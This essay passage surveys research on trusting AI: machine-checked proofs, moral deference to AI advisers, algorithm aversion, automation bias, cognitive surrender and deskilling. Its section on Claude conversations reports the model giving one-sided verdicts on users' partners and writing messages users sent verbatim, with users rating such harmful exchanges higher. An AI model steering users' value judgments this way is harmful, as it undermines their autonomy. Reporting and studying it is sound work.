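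The weak point is the assumption that the sources make mistakes independently. AI systems that learned from much the same text may well make the same mistakes, as doctors with the same teachers do. If the two sources in the earlier example gave the same wrong answer in half of the cases where both were wrong, they would be right only 92% of the time when they agreed. When all but one of a group of systems share an error, the one without it can also look like the worst.

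How impressive a source seems is a poor guide to whether it is an authority. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, a 2026 paper on models that display their reasoning step by step, argues that the display encourages people to see the model as humanlike and as knowing more than they do. It proposes basing legitimate authority on an adequate understanding of what the particular system can and can't do. That understanding is harder to get than a good impression, but a non-expert can get some of it from test results.

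The best method, where possible, is to check the answer itself. Few people could find the two prime factors of 8,633 in their heads, but anyone told that they are 89 and 97 can multiply them to check, without relying on the source's ability or honesty.

### The Riemann hypothesis

A striking example of checking comes from mathematics. The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, states that all the non-trivial zeros of the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers, lie on a single line. This would tightly limit how far the number of primes below a given size can stray from its expected value. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. He published no paper, only about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check.

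A day later, Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct. Mathlib is Lean's shared library of mathematics. The volunteers applied four tests:

1. The statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib is correct. Experts in number theory and in Lean had already vetted it.
2. The code compiles. Dozens of people ran it and got the same result.
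3. The code proves that statement and not some other one. Two independent tools confirmed the match.
4. Every step is valid. Lean's own checking program accepted the proof, and so did several others that outsiders had written in different programming languages.

*A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard posted these tests eight days before the proof appeared, so nobody could have chosen them to suit it. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports a separate check on university servers. All 175,187 files compiled, the theorems rested only on Lean's three standard axioms, and an independently written checker found no errors in the 1,484,729 declarations the theorems depend on.

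A mathematician who believes the hypothesis on this basis relies on the experts who vetted one short statement and on several small programs that can only check steps. She is not deferring to Claude. Claude's track record and honesty are irrelevant, since a proof from a predatory expert would be just as good if it passed the same checks. The programs understand no number theory, yet few people would call her belief unwarranted. Ferrario and his co-authors could say that the true authority is the whole community of people and tools. Sparrow and his colleagues can point out that named groups of people put their reputations behind the result. Both descriptions seem right, and neither requires anyone to understand the proof.

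Torres describes a contrasting case from the day Alpöge released his code, when another mathematician posted a 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, written by a human, Alessandro Masullo. Within hours, readers using AI models reported problems in it. People could read Masullo's argument but had no reason yet to believe it.

So far, nobody can give a complete account of the Lean proof in ordinary mathematical language. Alpöge released it before he had mastered much of the surrounding mathematics. Within two days Rubinstein had written a 265-page guide with the help of three AI systems, but it derives the hypothesis from thirteen claims that it doesn't prove. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) offers a much shorter derivation but leaves a crucial bound unproved. According to *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026),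 a written version would run to about 60,000 pages. Alpöge first put it at more than 250,000, but later said that was a joke. He expects most of the argument to be unnecessary.

Mathematicians can now use the Riemann hypothesis freely, and every theorem that assumed it now holds unconditionally. But someone who doesn't understand why the proof works can't teach it, or tell which of its ideas would help with a different problem and which step would fail if one assumption changed. Most mathematicians already believed the hypothesis was true, so this understanding was a large part of what they wanted from a proof. The lack of it may well be temporary. People can study a correct proof, shorten it and ask a machine to explain it, and Rubinstein's page already records a check of a shortened version from 25 November.

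Diagnosis has no equivalent of the proof checker Lean, so the doctor has to rely on track records and agreement. Even those are hard to use for moral questions.

### Deferring about right and wrong

A doctor has a dying patient who has not asked how long he has left. She knows his prognosis, his family and his temperament, but can't decide whether to tell him. An AI system advises her to tell him, and she does so only because it advised her to. She already had all the medical and personal information that the system had, so she is taking its word on the moral question itself. Sarah McGrath calls this pure moral deference in *The Puzzle of Pure Moral Deference* (2009).

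Many people find it odd to defer on a moral question, but not on a diagnosis. This is puzzling, because if some moral views are true and some judges are better at finding them, deferring to those judges should be as sensible as deferring to a good radiologist.

Alison Hills gives one explanation in *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009). Her example is Eleanor, who has always enjoyed eating meat but realises that it raises moral questions. Instead of thinking about them, she asks a friend, who tells her that eating meat is wrong. If the friend is reliable, Eleanor may now know that it is wrong, but she lacks moral understanding, which Hills defines as a set of abilities. A person who understands why something is wrong can follow an explanation of it, explain it in her own words, and judge similar cases correctly when the details change. Eleanor can do none of this. If she gives up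 meat, she does the right thing but deserves less credit, because she isn't responding to the reasons that make it right. Philip Nickel had argued similarly in *Moral Testimony and Its Authority* (2001) that an action is morally good only if the person recognises the moral reasons for it, and that morality therefore requires her to act from understanding.

This explains why deference is second best, but it doesn't show that an ignorant person should avoid it. In *A Defense of Moral Deference* (2014), David Enoch argues that she may be obliged to defer because of the risk to other people. His example is a man who tends to support his country's wars when they begin and regret it later, and who has a friend with much better judgment. When the next war comes, he should defer to the friend. With the numbers from the diagnosis example, the doctor would treat 70 patients out of 100 rightly by her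 own moral judgment and 90 by following a better judge. Insisting on her own judgment seems self-indulgent, because she would wrong 20 more people in order to earn more credit for the rest.

Paulina Sliwa, in *In Defense of Moral Testimony* (2012), questions whether relying on moral advice is wrong in itself. People often ask friends for it when a decision is hard, and we usually think better of them for asking. Deference looks bad mainly when the question is so easy that needing to ask reveals an existing moral failing, as when a man has to be told not to humiliate his children.

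These replies seem to me successful against the charge that moral deference is always defective.

A harder difficulty is that Enoch's argument works only for someone who can tell who the better judge is. McGrath raises this in *Skepticism about Moral Expertise as a Puzzle for Moral Realism* (2011). We can check a weather forecaster's record because we can see whether it rained, but no medical test will show the doctor whether she should have told the patient. To check a moral adviser's record, she would need independent access to the moral truth, and if she had that, she would hardly need the adviser.

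Agreement doesn't help much either, because the arithmetic for three sources depends on independent errors. People who grew up in one society tend to share its prejudices, as do models trained on its books. Consistency is easier to test. If a system's advice changes when only the patient's name is changed to suggest a different religion, at least one of its answers is probably wrong. But a uniformly callous adviser would pass that test. A person's own later judgment is another partial check. In Enoch's example, the man can notice without a theory of just war that he keeps ending up agreeing with his friend once he has calmed down.

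Alberto Giubilini and Julian Savulescu's proposal in *The Artificial Moral Advisor* (2018) avoids much of this difficulty. They adapt the philosopher Roderick Firth's "ideal observer", an imaginary judge who is disinterested, dispassionate and consistent. Firth's observer gives everyone the same verdict, whereas their adviser would start from the user's own principles and values and work out what these imply in her situation. Two doctors might therefore get different advice about the same patient if one cares most about honesty and the other about preventing distress. Giubilini and Savulescu argue that this would respect the user's autonomy, and even increase it, because people often fail to live by their own values through bias or haste.

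Such a system needs to be reliable only about facts and about what follows from what, and a user can check both to some extent. But its advice is only as good as the values it starts from, so it would help a bigot become more consistent in his bigotry. A user who just reads off the answer also gains little understanding. Francisco Lara and Jan Deckers, in *Artificial Intelligence as a Socratic Assistant for Moral Enhancement* (2020), prefer a system that questions the user and exposes gaps in her reasoning, leaving the conclusion to her. That directly answers the objection from Hills and Nickel, though it would be slow to use at a patient's bedside.

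### How people use moral advice from chatbots

Ordinary chatbots follow neither design consistently, and they often give a verdict. *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (2025), by Danica Dillion and colleagues, reports two studies of how people rate chatbots' moral advice. In one, 501 American adults rated explanations of moral judgments and found those by OpenAI's GPT-3.5 more moral, trustworthy and thoughtful than those by other Americans. In the other, 900 people rated advice on 50 dilemmas from "The Ethicist", a *New York Times* column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. The participants found advice from the later model GPT-4o slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's, and about equally nuanced.

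Both models are now old, and a current one might do better. But the study measured how good the advice seemed, and McGrath's problem applies to the raters too. The models also used more moral and more positive language than the humans did, which may explain part of their lead. The results are good evidence that people will accept a machine as a moral adviser, but weak evidence that they should. *Perceiving AI as an Epistemic Authority or Algority* (Cabitza, 2026) reports a user study in which general trust in automation was a primary factor in whether people treated AI as an authority, while their moral attitudes affected how far they deferred on ethically sensitive matters.

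For *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Mrinank Sharma and colleagues used automated, privacy-preserving methods to analyse about 1.5 million real conversations with Claude from a week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that could lead users to hold false beliefs, make value judgments that aren't really their own, or act against their values. In a typical conversation of the second kind, a user describes a quarrel and asks who was in the wrong, and Claude gives a definite verdict on a partner or relative without hearing their side. In some conversations, Claude wrote entire personal messages, which users appeared to send word for word.

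The potential for distorted value judgments was severe in about one conversation in 2,100, or roughly 700 conversations in the sample. At that rate, a service that handled 100 million conversations a day would have nearly 50,000 such cases daily. The severe rate was one in 1,300 for false beliefs and one in 6,000 for actions. Milder forms were much more common, at between one in 50 and one in 70, and rates were highest in personal matters such as relationships. These figures measure potential for harm, since the researchers usually couldn't see what users did afterwards. Sliwa would also point out that asking for a verdict doesn't show that someone has stopped thinking.

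Users gave higher ratings to conversations with more potential for harm. This suggests that user satisfaction is an unreliable guide to whether an AI is a good moral adviser, and a company that trains its models on such ratings has reason to be cautious. But users gave lower ratings than average to conversations where they appeared to have already adopted Claude's value judgments or acted on its advice, and some said they should have listened to their own intuition.

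## How much people rely on machine advice

The earlier figures imply that our doctor should follow her diagnostic system in nearly every disagreement. Psychologists have studied for decades whether people do anything like this. Some experiments suggest that people ignore machines that judge better than they do, and others suggest that people accept wrong advice from machines when they could easily have caught the mistake. Both findings seem to be right, and the same person can make both errors on the same day.

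### Weight on advice

In the standard experiment, a participant makes an estimate, receives some advice, and then makes a final estimate. Her weight on advice is the fraction of the distance to the advice that she moves:

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose someone guesses from a photograph that a man weighs 140 pounds. The advice is 160 pounds, and her final estimate is 149. She has moved 9 pounds out of a possible 20, so her weight on advice is 0.45. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means she adopted it outright.

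A person who gets advice from someone picked at random should usually move her estimate halfway toward it. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) report in *Algorithm appreciation* that people typically move only 30% to 35% of the way. So people give advice too little weight even when no machine is involved.

A better adviser deserves more weight. Suppose the participant's guesses have a typical error (a standard deviation) of 20 pounds and the machine's have one of 10, and that the errors are independent and don't lean high or low. Her best weight on the machine's guess is then 0.8, which brings her typical error down to about 9 pounds. With any weight below 0.6, she would do better to copy the machine. At 0.45, for example, her typical error is about 12 pounds. She can therefore give the machine's advice more weight than she would give any human's, improve greatly on her own guess, and still be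 less accurate than the machine.

### Aversion and appreciation

In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked 361 people to act as business school admissions officers. Participants used application data to predict how real students had ranked, by percentile, among their classmates. A statistical model made predictions from the same data. Before the main task, some participants saw the model's predictions for 15 students alongside the true results, some saw how their own predictions turned out, some saw both, and some saw neither. Everyone then chose whether their pay would depend on the model's predictions or their own for ten more students.

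People who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it, even though it was more accurate. This happened in all four of the studies that varied what people saw, including two about airline passenger numbers in which human errors were nearly twice as large as the model's. Across all five studies, 83% of the people who saw both sets of predictions saw the model do better, yet they were among the least likely to choose it. Seeing their own errors didn't put people off their own predictions in the same way. Dietvorst and colleagues compare this to a driver who excuses his own bad choice of route but stops trusting a GPS that makes the same mistake.

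Part of this reaction was reasonable. In the first study, participants who had seen no results guessed that the model would come within five percentiles of the truth 47% of the time, but it did so only about 18% of the time. Those who had seen only the model's results guessed 28%, which was still too high but much closer. They were wrong to conclude that they should rely on themselves instead, because their own predictions came that close only 14% of the time. Most participants who had seen both the model's results and their own still bet on themselves, even though they rated the model as slightly better.

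Four years later, Logg and colleagues seemed to find the opposite. They gave all participants the same advice and changed only its stated source. In one experiment, the advice was that a man in a photograph weighed 163 pounds, one pound less than he really did. Participants gave this advice a weight of 0.45 if they thought it came from an algorithm and 0.30 if they thought it came from other people. They also gave more weight to algorithmic advice when predicting songs' chart positions (0.37 against 0.21) and how attractive one stranger would find another (0.38 against 0.26). Logg and colleagues asked 119 academic researchers to predict this last result, and on average the researchers expected people to prefer human advice.

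The two sets of experiments are consistent. Logg's participants hadn't seen the algorithm make mistakes, and Dietvorst's were at least as willing to rely on the model as on themselves until they saw its results. People's choices also depended on whose judgment the algorithm would replace. When Logg and colleagues reused the airline task without showing past performance, 88% of people chose the algorithm over another participant, but only 66% chose it over themselves. Dietvorst and colleagues had noticed a similar gap, and suggested that aversion may be stronger in people whom the algorithm threatens to replace.

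The words "aversion" and "appreciation" refer to different comparisons. Someone appreciates an algorithm, in Logg's sense, if she gives its advice more weight than she would give the same advice from a person. She is averse to it, in the sense that matters for accuracy, if she gives its advice less weight than it deserves. Many people do both. In one experiment, participants learned that the algorithm's advice was based on the guesses of 314 people. They should have more or less adopted it, but they gave it a weight of only 0.34, compared with 0.24 for advice from a single person.

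Experts may be harder to persuade. Logg and colleagues also tested 70 professionals in American national security, who relied little on advice from any source. With advice from an algorithm, their forecasts were less accurate than those of ordinary people who received the same advice. Luck may have affected this result, because the study used only three forecasts and the advice was badly wrong on one of them. The professionals' reluctance to change their answers is better evidence, because they were also reluctant when guessing a man's weight from a photograph, a task in which they had no special expertise.

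Later reviews suggest that attitudes to AI depend on the task. MIT Sloan describes a meta-analysis that pooled results from more than 160 studies and 80,000 participants. Its co-author Jackson Lu, quoted in MIT's *How we really judge AI*, argues that people prefer AI only if they think it is more capable than a human and see no need for personal treatment. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) found that consumers were slightly averse to AI on average, but concluded that this aversion is changing fast and often results from how researchers study it.

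People can also say they prefer human advice but rate AI advice higher when they read it. Osborne and Bailey (2025), in *Me vs. the machine?*, asked people whether they would rather have advice from an AI or a human on ten topics. They leaned towards AI only for technology, and were most opposed to it for dating and relationships. A second group then rated the quality of dating advice without knowing who had written it, and gave ChatGPT's advice an average of 6.0 and online workers' advice 5.0. A third group read only ChatGPT's advice, and rated it 5.4 if they knew where it came from and 5.7 if they thought a person had written it. This difference of 0.3 is much smaller than the 1.0 between ChatGPT's advice and the workers'. However, the human advisers were strangers, and rating advice is different from acting on it. Some of the Claude users whom Sharma and colleagues studied did seem to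 act on Claude's advice.

### Calibrated trust and automation bias

John Lee and Katrina See's *Trust in Automation* (2004) is the best-known account of how much people should rely on machines. They distinguish trust, an attitude, from reliance, a behaviour. A doctor with no time to check may rely on a system she distrusts, and one who is very sure of herself may ignore a system she trusts. Trust can rest on how well the system has performed, how it works, or what its designers meant it to do. Trust is calibrated when it matches what the system can do. Otherwise, people may trust a system so much that they use it where it fails, or so little that they leave a good one unused.

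Lee and See also want trust to have resolution and specificity. A doctor's trust has poor resolution if it barely changes when a system's accuracy drops from 90% to 60%. Her trust is specific if it applies to particular functions or times, such as reading rashes or the period since the last update.

Specificity matters because people can rely on a machine the right amount overall but in the wrong cases. Suppose a system chooses between two diagnoses and is right for 90 of 100 patients, and a doctor overrides it ten times. If she overrides its ten mistakes, every patient gets the right diagnosis. If she picks ten patients at random, she can expect to correct one mistake and introduce nine, leaving 82 patients with the right diagnosis. She follows the system equally often in both cases, so measuring only how often she follows it would not reveal the difference.

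Automation bias is following a machine's output when available evidence shows it is wrong. Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka introduced the term in the 1990s, partly through work on aircraft cockpits. They distinguish errors of commission from errors of omission. A pilot makes the first kind if he shuts down a healthy engine because of a false warning, even though his other instruments look normal, and the second if he overlooks a fault because no warning came on.

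People probably rely on machine advice for several reasons. Reading a machine's output takes less effort than gathering evidence, so people use it as a shortcut. Once they have seen the output, they may look mainly for evidence that supports it. They may also feel less responsible for a task they share with a machine, much as people do in a group. It is also hard to keep looking for errors that rarely happen. If a system is right 99% of the time, a doctor who carefully checks 20 diagnoses a day will find about one error in a working week. She may sensibly decide to focus on other work, but then she will probably miss that error, and in time she may lose the skill to spot it.

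### People with AI against AI alone

Companies often justify an AI tool by showing that people do better with it than without it. A more demanding test is whether they also do better than the AI alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. They measured differences with Hedges' *g*, roughly the gap between two average scores divided by how much individual scores vary. A *g* of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

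People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.64, but fell 0.23 short of whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. The shortfall depended heavily on which of the two was better.

| Experiments | People with AI, compared with the better of the two alone |
|---|---|
| All | −0.23 |
| AI better than people | −0.54 |
| People better than AI | +0.46 |
| Choosing between options | −0.27 |
| Creating content | +0.19 |

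The last figure could easily be due to chance, though the difference between choosing and creating probably isn't.

One research team used the same experimental design for several tasks, with an AI that was right 73% of the time. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better to copy it. When classifying pictures of birds, people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI, which was better than either alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust themselves.

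The figures fit this explanation. If people and the AI made independent errors about the reviews, you would expect 69% accuracy from people who kept their own opinion in a random 22% of disagreements. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) also gives poorly calibrated trust as the cause. If errors about the birds were independent too, at least one of the person and the AI would be right about 95% of the time, so people must have chosen well between the two to reach 90%.

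These results might be out of date. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) points out that the experiments predate today's language models and mostly used systems that sort things into categories. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the shortfall disappeared when Vaccaro and colleagues looked only at studies from 2022 and 2023.

Nearly the same pattern has since reappeared. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, cover 1,955 results from 420 papers, all on generative AI. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53, and worse than the better of the two by 0.35. The second figure is less secure because most experiments never measured the AI alone, which left only 171 results. AI agents also selected the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. Even so, the similarity is striking because the two sets of studies are almost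 entirely different.

The 2026 analysis includes only peer-reviewed work, so many of the experiments must have used models that better ones have since replaced. Newer models won't necessarily remove the shortfall, because they will outperform their users on more tasks, and human involvement has tended to reduce accuracy on such tasks. A hospital may have other reasons to keep a doctor in charge of diagnosis, such as having someone to hold accountable, but giving the doctor the final say may not make the diagnoses more accurate.

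### Cognitive surrender

A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. How much does the ball cost? The answer is 5 cents, but many people first think of 10. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave people seven questions of this type, each with a tempting wrong answer. In their first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult a version of ChatGPT inside the survey. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some questions, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the others, with a short explanation either way.

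People working alone were right 45.8% of the time. Those who could consult the chatbot were right 71.0% of the time when it had the right answer and 31.5% when it had the wrong one. They consulted it on just over half of the questions. When they did, they followed 93% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones.

Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt an AI's answer with little scrutiny. They distinguish it from sensibly handing over part of a task, such as arithmetic to a calculator. But they infer surrender from people's answers, and someone who was convinced by the chatbot's explanation after thinking hard about it would give the same answer. The 80% figure also overstates the chatbot's influence, since many people would have given the tempting answer without the chatbot. The drop from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure of the harm.

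Following the chatbot wasn't obviously foolish either. Someone who gets fewer than half of these questions right should usually defer to a source she believes gets nearly all of them right, and people have some reason to believe this of ChatGPT. The participants can still be faulted, because they could have checked the answer. If the ball costs 10 cents, the bat costs $1.10, and together they cost $1.20, which is more than the total given in the question.

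The experiment is also evidence of too little reliance. If people kept behaving the same way, access to the chatbot would improve their accuracy as long as it was right more than 36% of the time. With a chatbot that was right 90% of the time, they would be right about 67% of the time, which is much better than they did alone but much worse than the chatbot, partly because they often wouldn't ask it.

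Access to the chatbot also raised people's confidence more than their accuracy. Average confidence was 77% with the chatbot and 65% without it, but accuracy was only about five points higher with it, because half of the chatbot's answers were wrong. Confidence was not significantly lower among people who happened to get more wrong answers from it.

In a second experiment, some participants had only 30 seconds per question. Those who rarely or never used the chatbot got 34% right. Those who used it more often got 71% right when its answer was right and 12% when it was wrong. Across the experiments, people who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong answers, and people who did well on a short intelligence test were less likely to.

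### Why people err both ways, and what helps

People know the reasons for their own opinion but often not for the adviser's, so their own tends to look better supported. This could explain why Logg's participants, who had to make an estimate before seeing any advice, didn't revise it far enough toward the advice. Shaw and Nave's participants could ask the chatbot before they had an opinion to defend, and accepting its answer saved them effort.

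The two kinds of machine also differed in how visible their mistakes were. Dietvorst's participants saw how far off each of the model's predictions was. A chatbot's wrong answer comes with a fluent explanation and looks much like a right one. If this difference matters as much as it seems to, people will rely too little on a good system whose errors are easy to see and too much on a worse one whose errors are hard to see. This is a conjecture, because the experiments differed in many other ways.

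Remedies for too little reliance won't necessarily help with too much. A little control over a model's predictions seems to be enough to make people use a model that predicts better than they do, but it doesn't protect those who already accept everything. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018) had 288 people predict students' scores on a maths test, and told them that a model's predictions were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Only 32% chose to use the model when they couldn't change its predictions. This rose to 76% when they could move each one by up to 10 percentiles, and to 73% when they could overrule half of them. People with these options made more accurate predictions, because more of them used the model. When the limit was 10 percentiles, they moved its predictions by less than 5 on average. A further study found that the size of the limit hardly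 affected how many people chose the model.

Explanations are a popular remedy, but the evidence for them is weak. In their 2024 review, Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither explanations nor statements of the AI's confidence made a significant difference. Their 2026 analysis found that people gained more from AI that explained its answers, but only when the gain was measured against people working alone. Stated confidence should in principle help users see which answers to doubt, but only if it is higher for right answers than for wrong ones. If a system gives every diagnosis a probability of 90%, the doctor can't use that figure to decide which ones to check.

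Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, think explanations may work if people also learn the right answer after each case. They reanalysed the 2024 data, comparing people who used AI with whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. People who got explanations without this feedback did 0.31 worse. Those who got both did 0.30 better, though the true difference could well be zero. Only 10 of the 74 studies gave any feedback, and none compared people who got it with people who didn't. The idea is still plausible, because people can hardly learn to recognise a bad explanation without finding out which ones led to wrong answers.

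Having people answer before they see a machine's advice can protect them from bad advice, but it can also lead them to underuse good advice. Osborne and Bailey found that people who wrote their own dating advice before reading ChatGPT's rated its advice slightly higher for quality. Zana Buçinca and colleagues, in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), tested several ways of making people think before they accept an AI's suggestion, including having them decide first. These methods reduced reliance on wrong suggestions more than explanations did, but people disliked the ones that worked best. The experiments on weight on advice also show that people who have committed to an answer tend to adjust it too little. Answering first is therefore probably a good policy when a system is unreliable, but it probably lowers accuracy when the system is right 90% of the time. Lange's recommendation that users keep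 forming their own opinions may make them somewhat less accurate as well as slower.

Shaw and Nave's third experiment had the most encouraging result. Some participants earned money for each right answer and learned immediately whether they had been right. These participants rejected 42% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20% for the others, and accepted slightly more of its right ones, so they relied on it more selectively. They still followed most of its wrong answers, and the experiment can't separate the effect of the money from that of the feedback.

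Feedback helped Shaw and Nave's participants, who could decide question by question and check each answer. It drove Dietvorst's participants away from a better model, but they had to choose once for all ten predictions and had little way of telling which of the model's predictions were bad. Berger and colleagues found something similar in three studies with detailed enough data. People learned to follow a better AI over time if they had useful signs of when it was right, but not otherwise. A doctor may wait weeks to learn the true diagnosis, if she ever does, so a hospital that wanted to train her this way would have to use old cases with known outcomes, including some that the system got wrong.

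Another option is to divide the work so that the doctor rarely has to decide whether to override the system. In most of the experiments in the 2024 review, the AI and the person each made the whole decision, and the person had the last word. Only three experiments assigned them separate parts in advance. The 2026 analysis found that people with AI did better when they divided some of the work with it, though the studies that did this may have differed in other ways. The doctor might examine the patient and find out what he is leaving out about his drinking, and the system might then use her findings to make a diagnosis.

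## What reliance does to human skill

A doctor who collects findings for a machine to interpret gets less practice at interpreting them. The hospital will probably still expect her to notice when the machine goes wrong and to take over if it breaks down. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) described operators of industrial plants and aircraft who were already in this position.

Engineers who automate a plant often think the operator is unreliable, but they leave him whatever tasks they can't work out how to automate. He usually has to watch the machine and step in during emergencies. An experienced operator can bring a process to a new level smoothly with a few actions, while a beginner overshoots and sends it swinging around the target. Bainbridge pointed out that after years of watching a machine, an experienced operator may have become a beginner again. He also has to take over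 when something is wrong and the job is harder than usual. In plants without automation, operators would arrive up to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for the process, but someone who takes over in an emergency has no time for this.

Watching is also hard; even a motivated person can't pay close attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which almost nothing happens. Making the operator write down the readings doesn't help much, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. The deeper problem is that the plant uses a computer because it makes these decisions better than a person does. Bainbridge called the operator's job "an impossible task", because the operator has little basis for deciding who is right when he and the computer disagree.

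She also worried that the automated plants of her day depended on the skills of former manual operators, and that their successors would never have those skills. Reliance can therefore do at least three kinds of damage. A person can lose a skill, never acquire it, or lose the ability to tell when the machine is wrong, even if she can still do much of the work. The Next Web's *Never-skilling* distinguishes the second kind from deskilling in the narrow sense. A refresher course may restore a skill that has faded, but it won't do much for someone who never learned it.

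### Pilots who rarely fly by hand

Airline pilots have worked with capable machines for longer than most professionals. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots had flown nearly 18,000 hours on average, mostly in aircraft with a computer that handles navigation.

The 16 pilots had lost little of their skill at flying by hand. Only two said they ever practised with neither the autopilot nor the display that shows a pilot how to move the controls. Even so, when the pilots flew an arrival this way, they went off course on only one of 48 occasions, and their errors were not significantly more common than with the autopilot on. They did much worse when they had to navigate without the computer. Only one pilot completed the arrival, the approach and an abandoned landing without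 a significant error. Seven misjudged the point at which they had to abandon the landing, and three descended below the minimum altitude on their charts.

The study can't prove that these pilots had once been better, because nobody tested them earlier or compared them with pilots who had flown without automation. Skill decay is still the most likely explanation, since all 16 had trained thoroughly in the older method of navigation and none had practised it recently. Pilots whose minds wandered more during the session also made more navigational errors. Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots may keep their skills if they pay attention to what the computer is doing. But mind-wandering could also have caused errors that day in pilots who had lost no skill.

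Hand-flying skills do seem to decay when the test is sensitive enough. *Flying the Needles* (2016) tested 126 randomly selected airline pilots on a hand-flown landing approach and found that long-haul pilots flew less precisely than short-haul ones. Recent practice predicted precision better than total experience did. A pilot can drift further from the ideal path than he used to and still stay within the limits Casner and colleagues allowed. Long-haul crews make only a few flights a month, so some of this decay would happen without automation. In *Diminishing Skills?* (2010), Gillen had 30 airline pilots fly five basic manoeuvres without automation, and they performed below the standard for an airline pilot's certificate.

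Pilots can keep up the manual flying skills that safety may depend on by practising more, and many airlines let them switch off the automation to do so. But Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025) reports that pilots avoid flying by hand because they don't want to set off alerts in the software that monitors their flights for safety.

### Endoscopists with the AI switched off

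During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can now mark suspicious spots on the screen as she works. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied what happened at four Polish centres when doctors who had started using such a system worked without it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, reports that this study was the only direct evidence of deskilling its search found.

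The study covered 19 experienced endoscopists and 1,443 colonoscopies done without AI. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients in the three months before their centres introduced AI, and in 22.4% in the three months after. If the patients were otherwise alike, the doctors missed adenomas in about one in five patients in whom they would previously have found one. But the study was not randomised, and a change in the season or in the kind of patients examined without AI could explain some of the drop.

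A Norwegian trial found no such drop. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They measured the share of patients in whom the doctor found a polyp at least 5 millimetres across. For the six experienced doctors, it was 28.3% before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. For the seven less experienced doctors, it was 31.9%, 39.5% and 36.3%, but the difference between the first and last phases almost disappeared when the researchers adjusted for which doctor did each examination.

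Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients, while the Norwegians had stopped. The effect might be a habit that fades once the AI is gone. Another study found that doctors' eyes move around the screen less when the AI is on, and this habit may have carried over to the Polish doctors' unaided work. A simpler possibility is that the experienced Norwegians never relied on AI much, since it didn't help them find more polyps, and people are unlikely to lose a skill they are still using.

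The same decline could also fit both results. For experienced doctors, the Norwegian margin of error includes a fall as large as 28% to about 23%, and the Polish one includes a fall as small as 28% to about 26%. A real decline to somewhere between 23% and 26% would therefore fit both studies, though they didn't measure quite the same thing. So far, it's reasonable to believe that experienced doctors who use AI can get worse at working without it, but not that the loss is large or lasting.

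### Students and programmers who never learn

The evidence that AI can stop people learning is stronger, because several researchers have run randomised experiments. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) describes one with nearly a thousand mathematics students at a high school in Turkey. In each of four sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, the students practised, and then they took an exam without help. Some classes practised with only their books and notes, some with an ordinary chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4, and some with a version that had been given the solutions and told to offer hints instead of answers.

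| Help during practice | Practice score | Exam score |
|---|---|---|
| Books and notes | 28% | 32% |
| Ordinary chatbot | 42% | 27% |
| Chatbot that gave hints | 65% | 32% |

The ordinary chatbot improved practice scores by about half and lowered exam scores by about a sixth. It gave the right answer only 51% of the time, but its mistakes don't seem to be the main cause of the lower exam scores. Bastani and colleagues found that the harm was not clearly greater on topics where the chatbot reasoned badly more often, and concluded that students were mostly using it to avoid thinking. If so, a chatbot that is always right won't solve the problem. The students who did worse on the exam didn't think they had done worse or learned less. Students in the group that got hints thought they had done better than they would have otherwise, but they hadn't.

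Each exam came right after the practice, so the experiment doesn't show what students remembered months later. It also can't separate the benefit of hints from that of accuracy, since only the chatbot that gave hints had the solutions.

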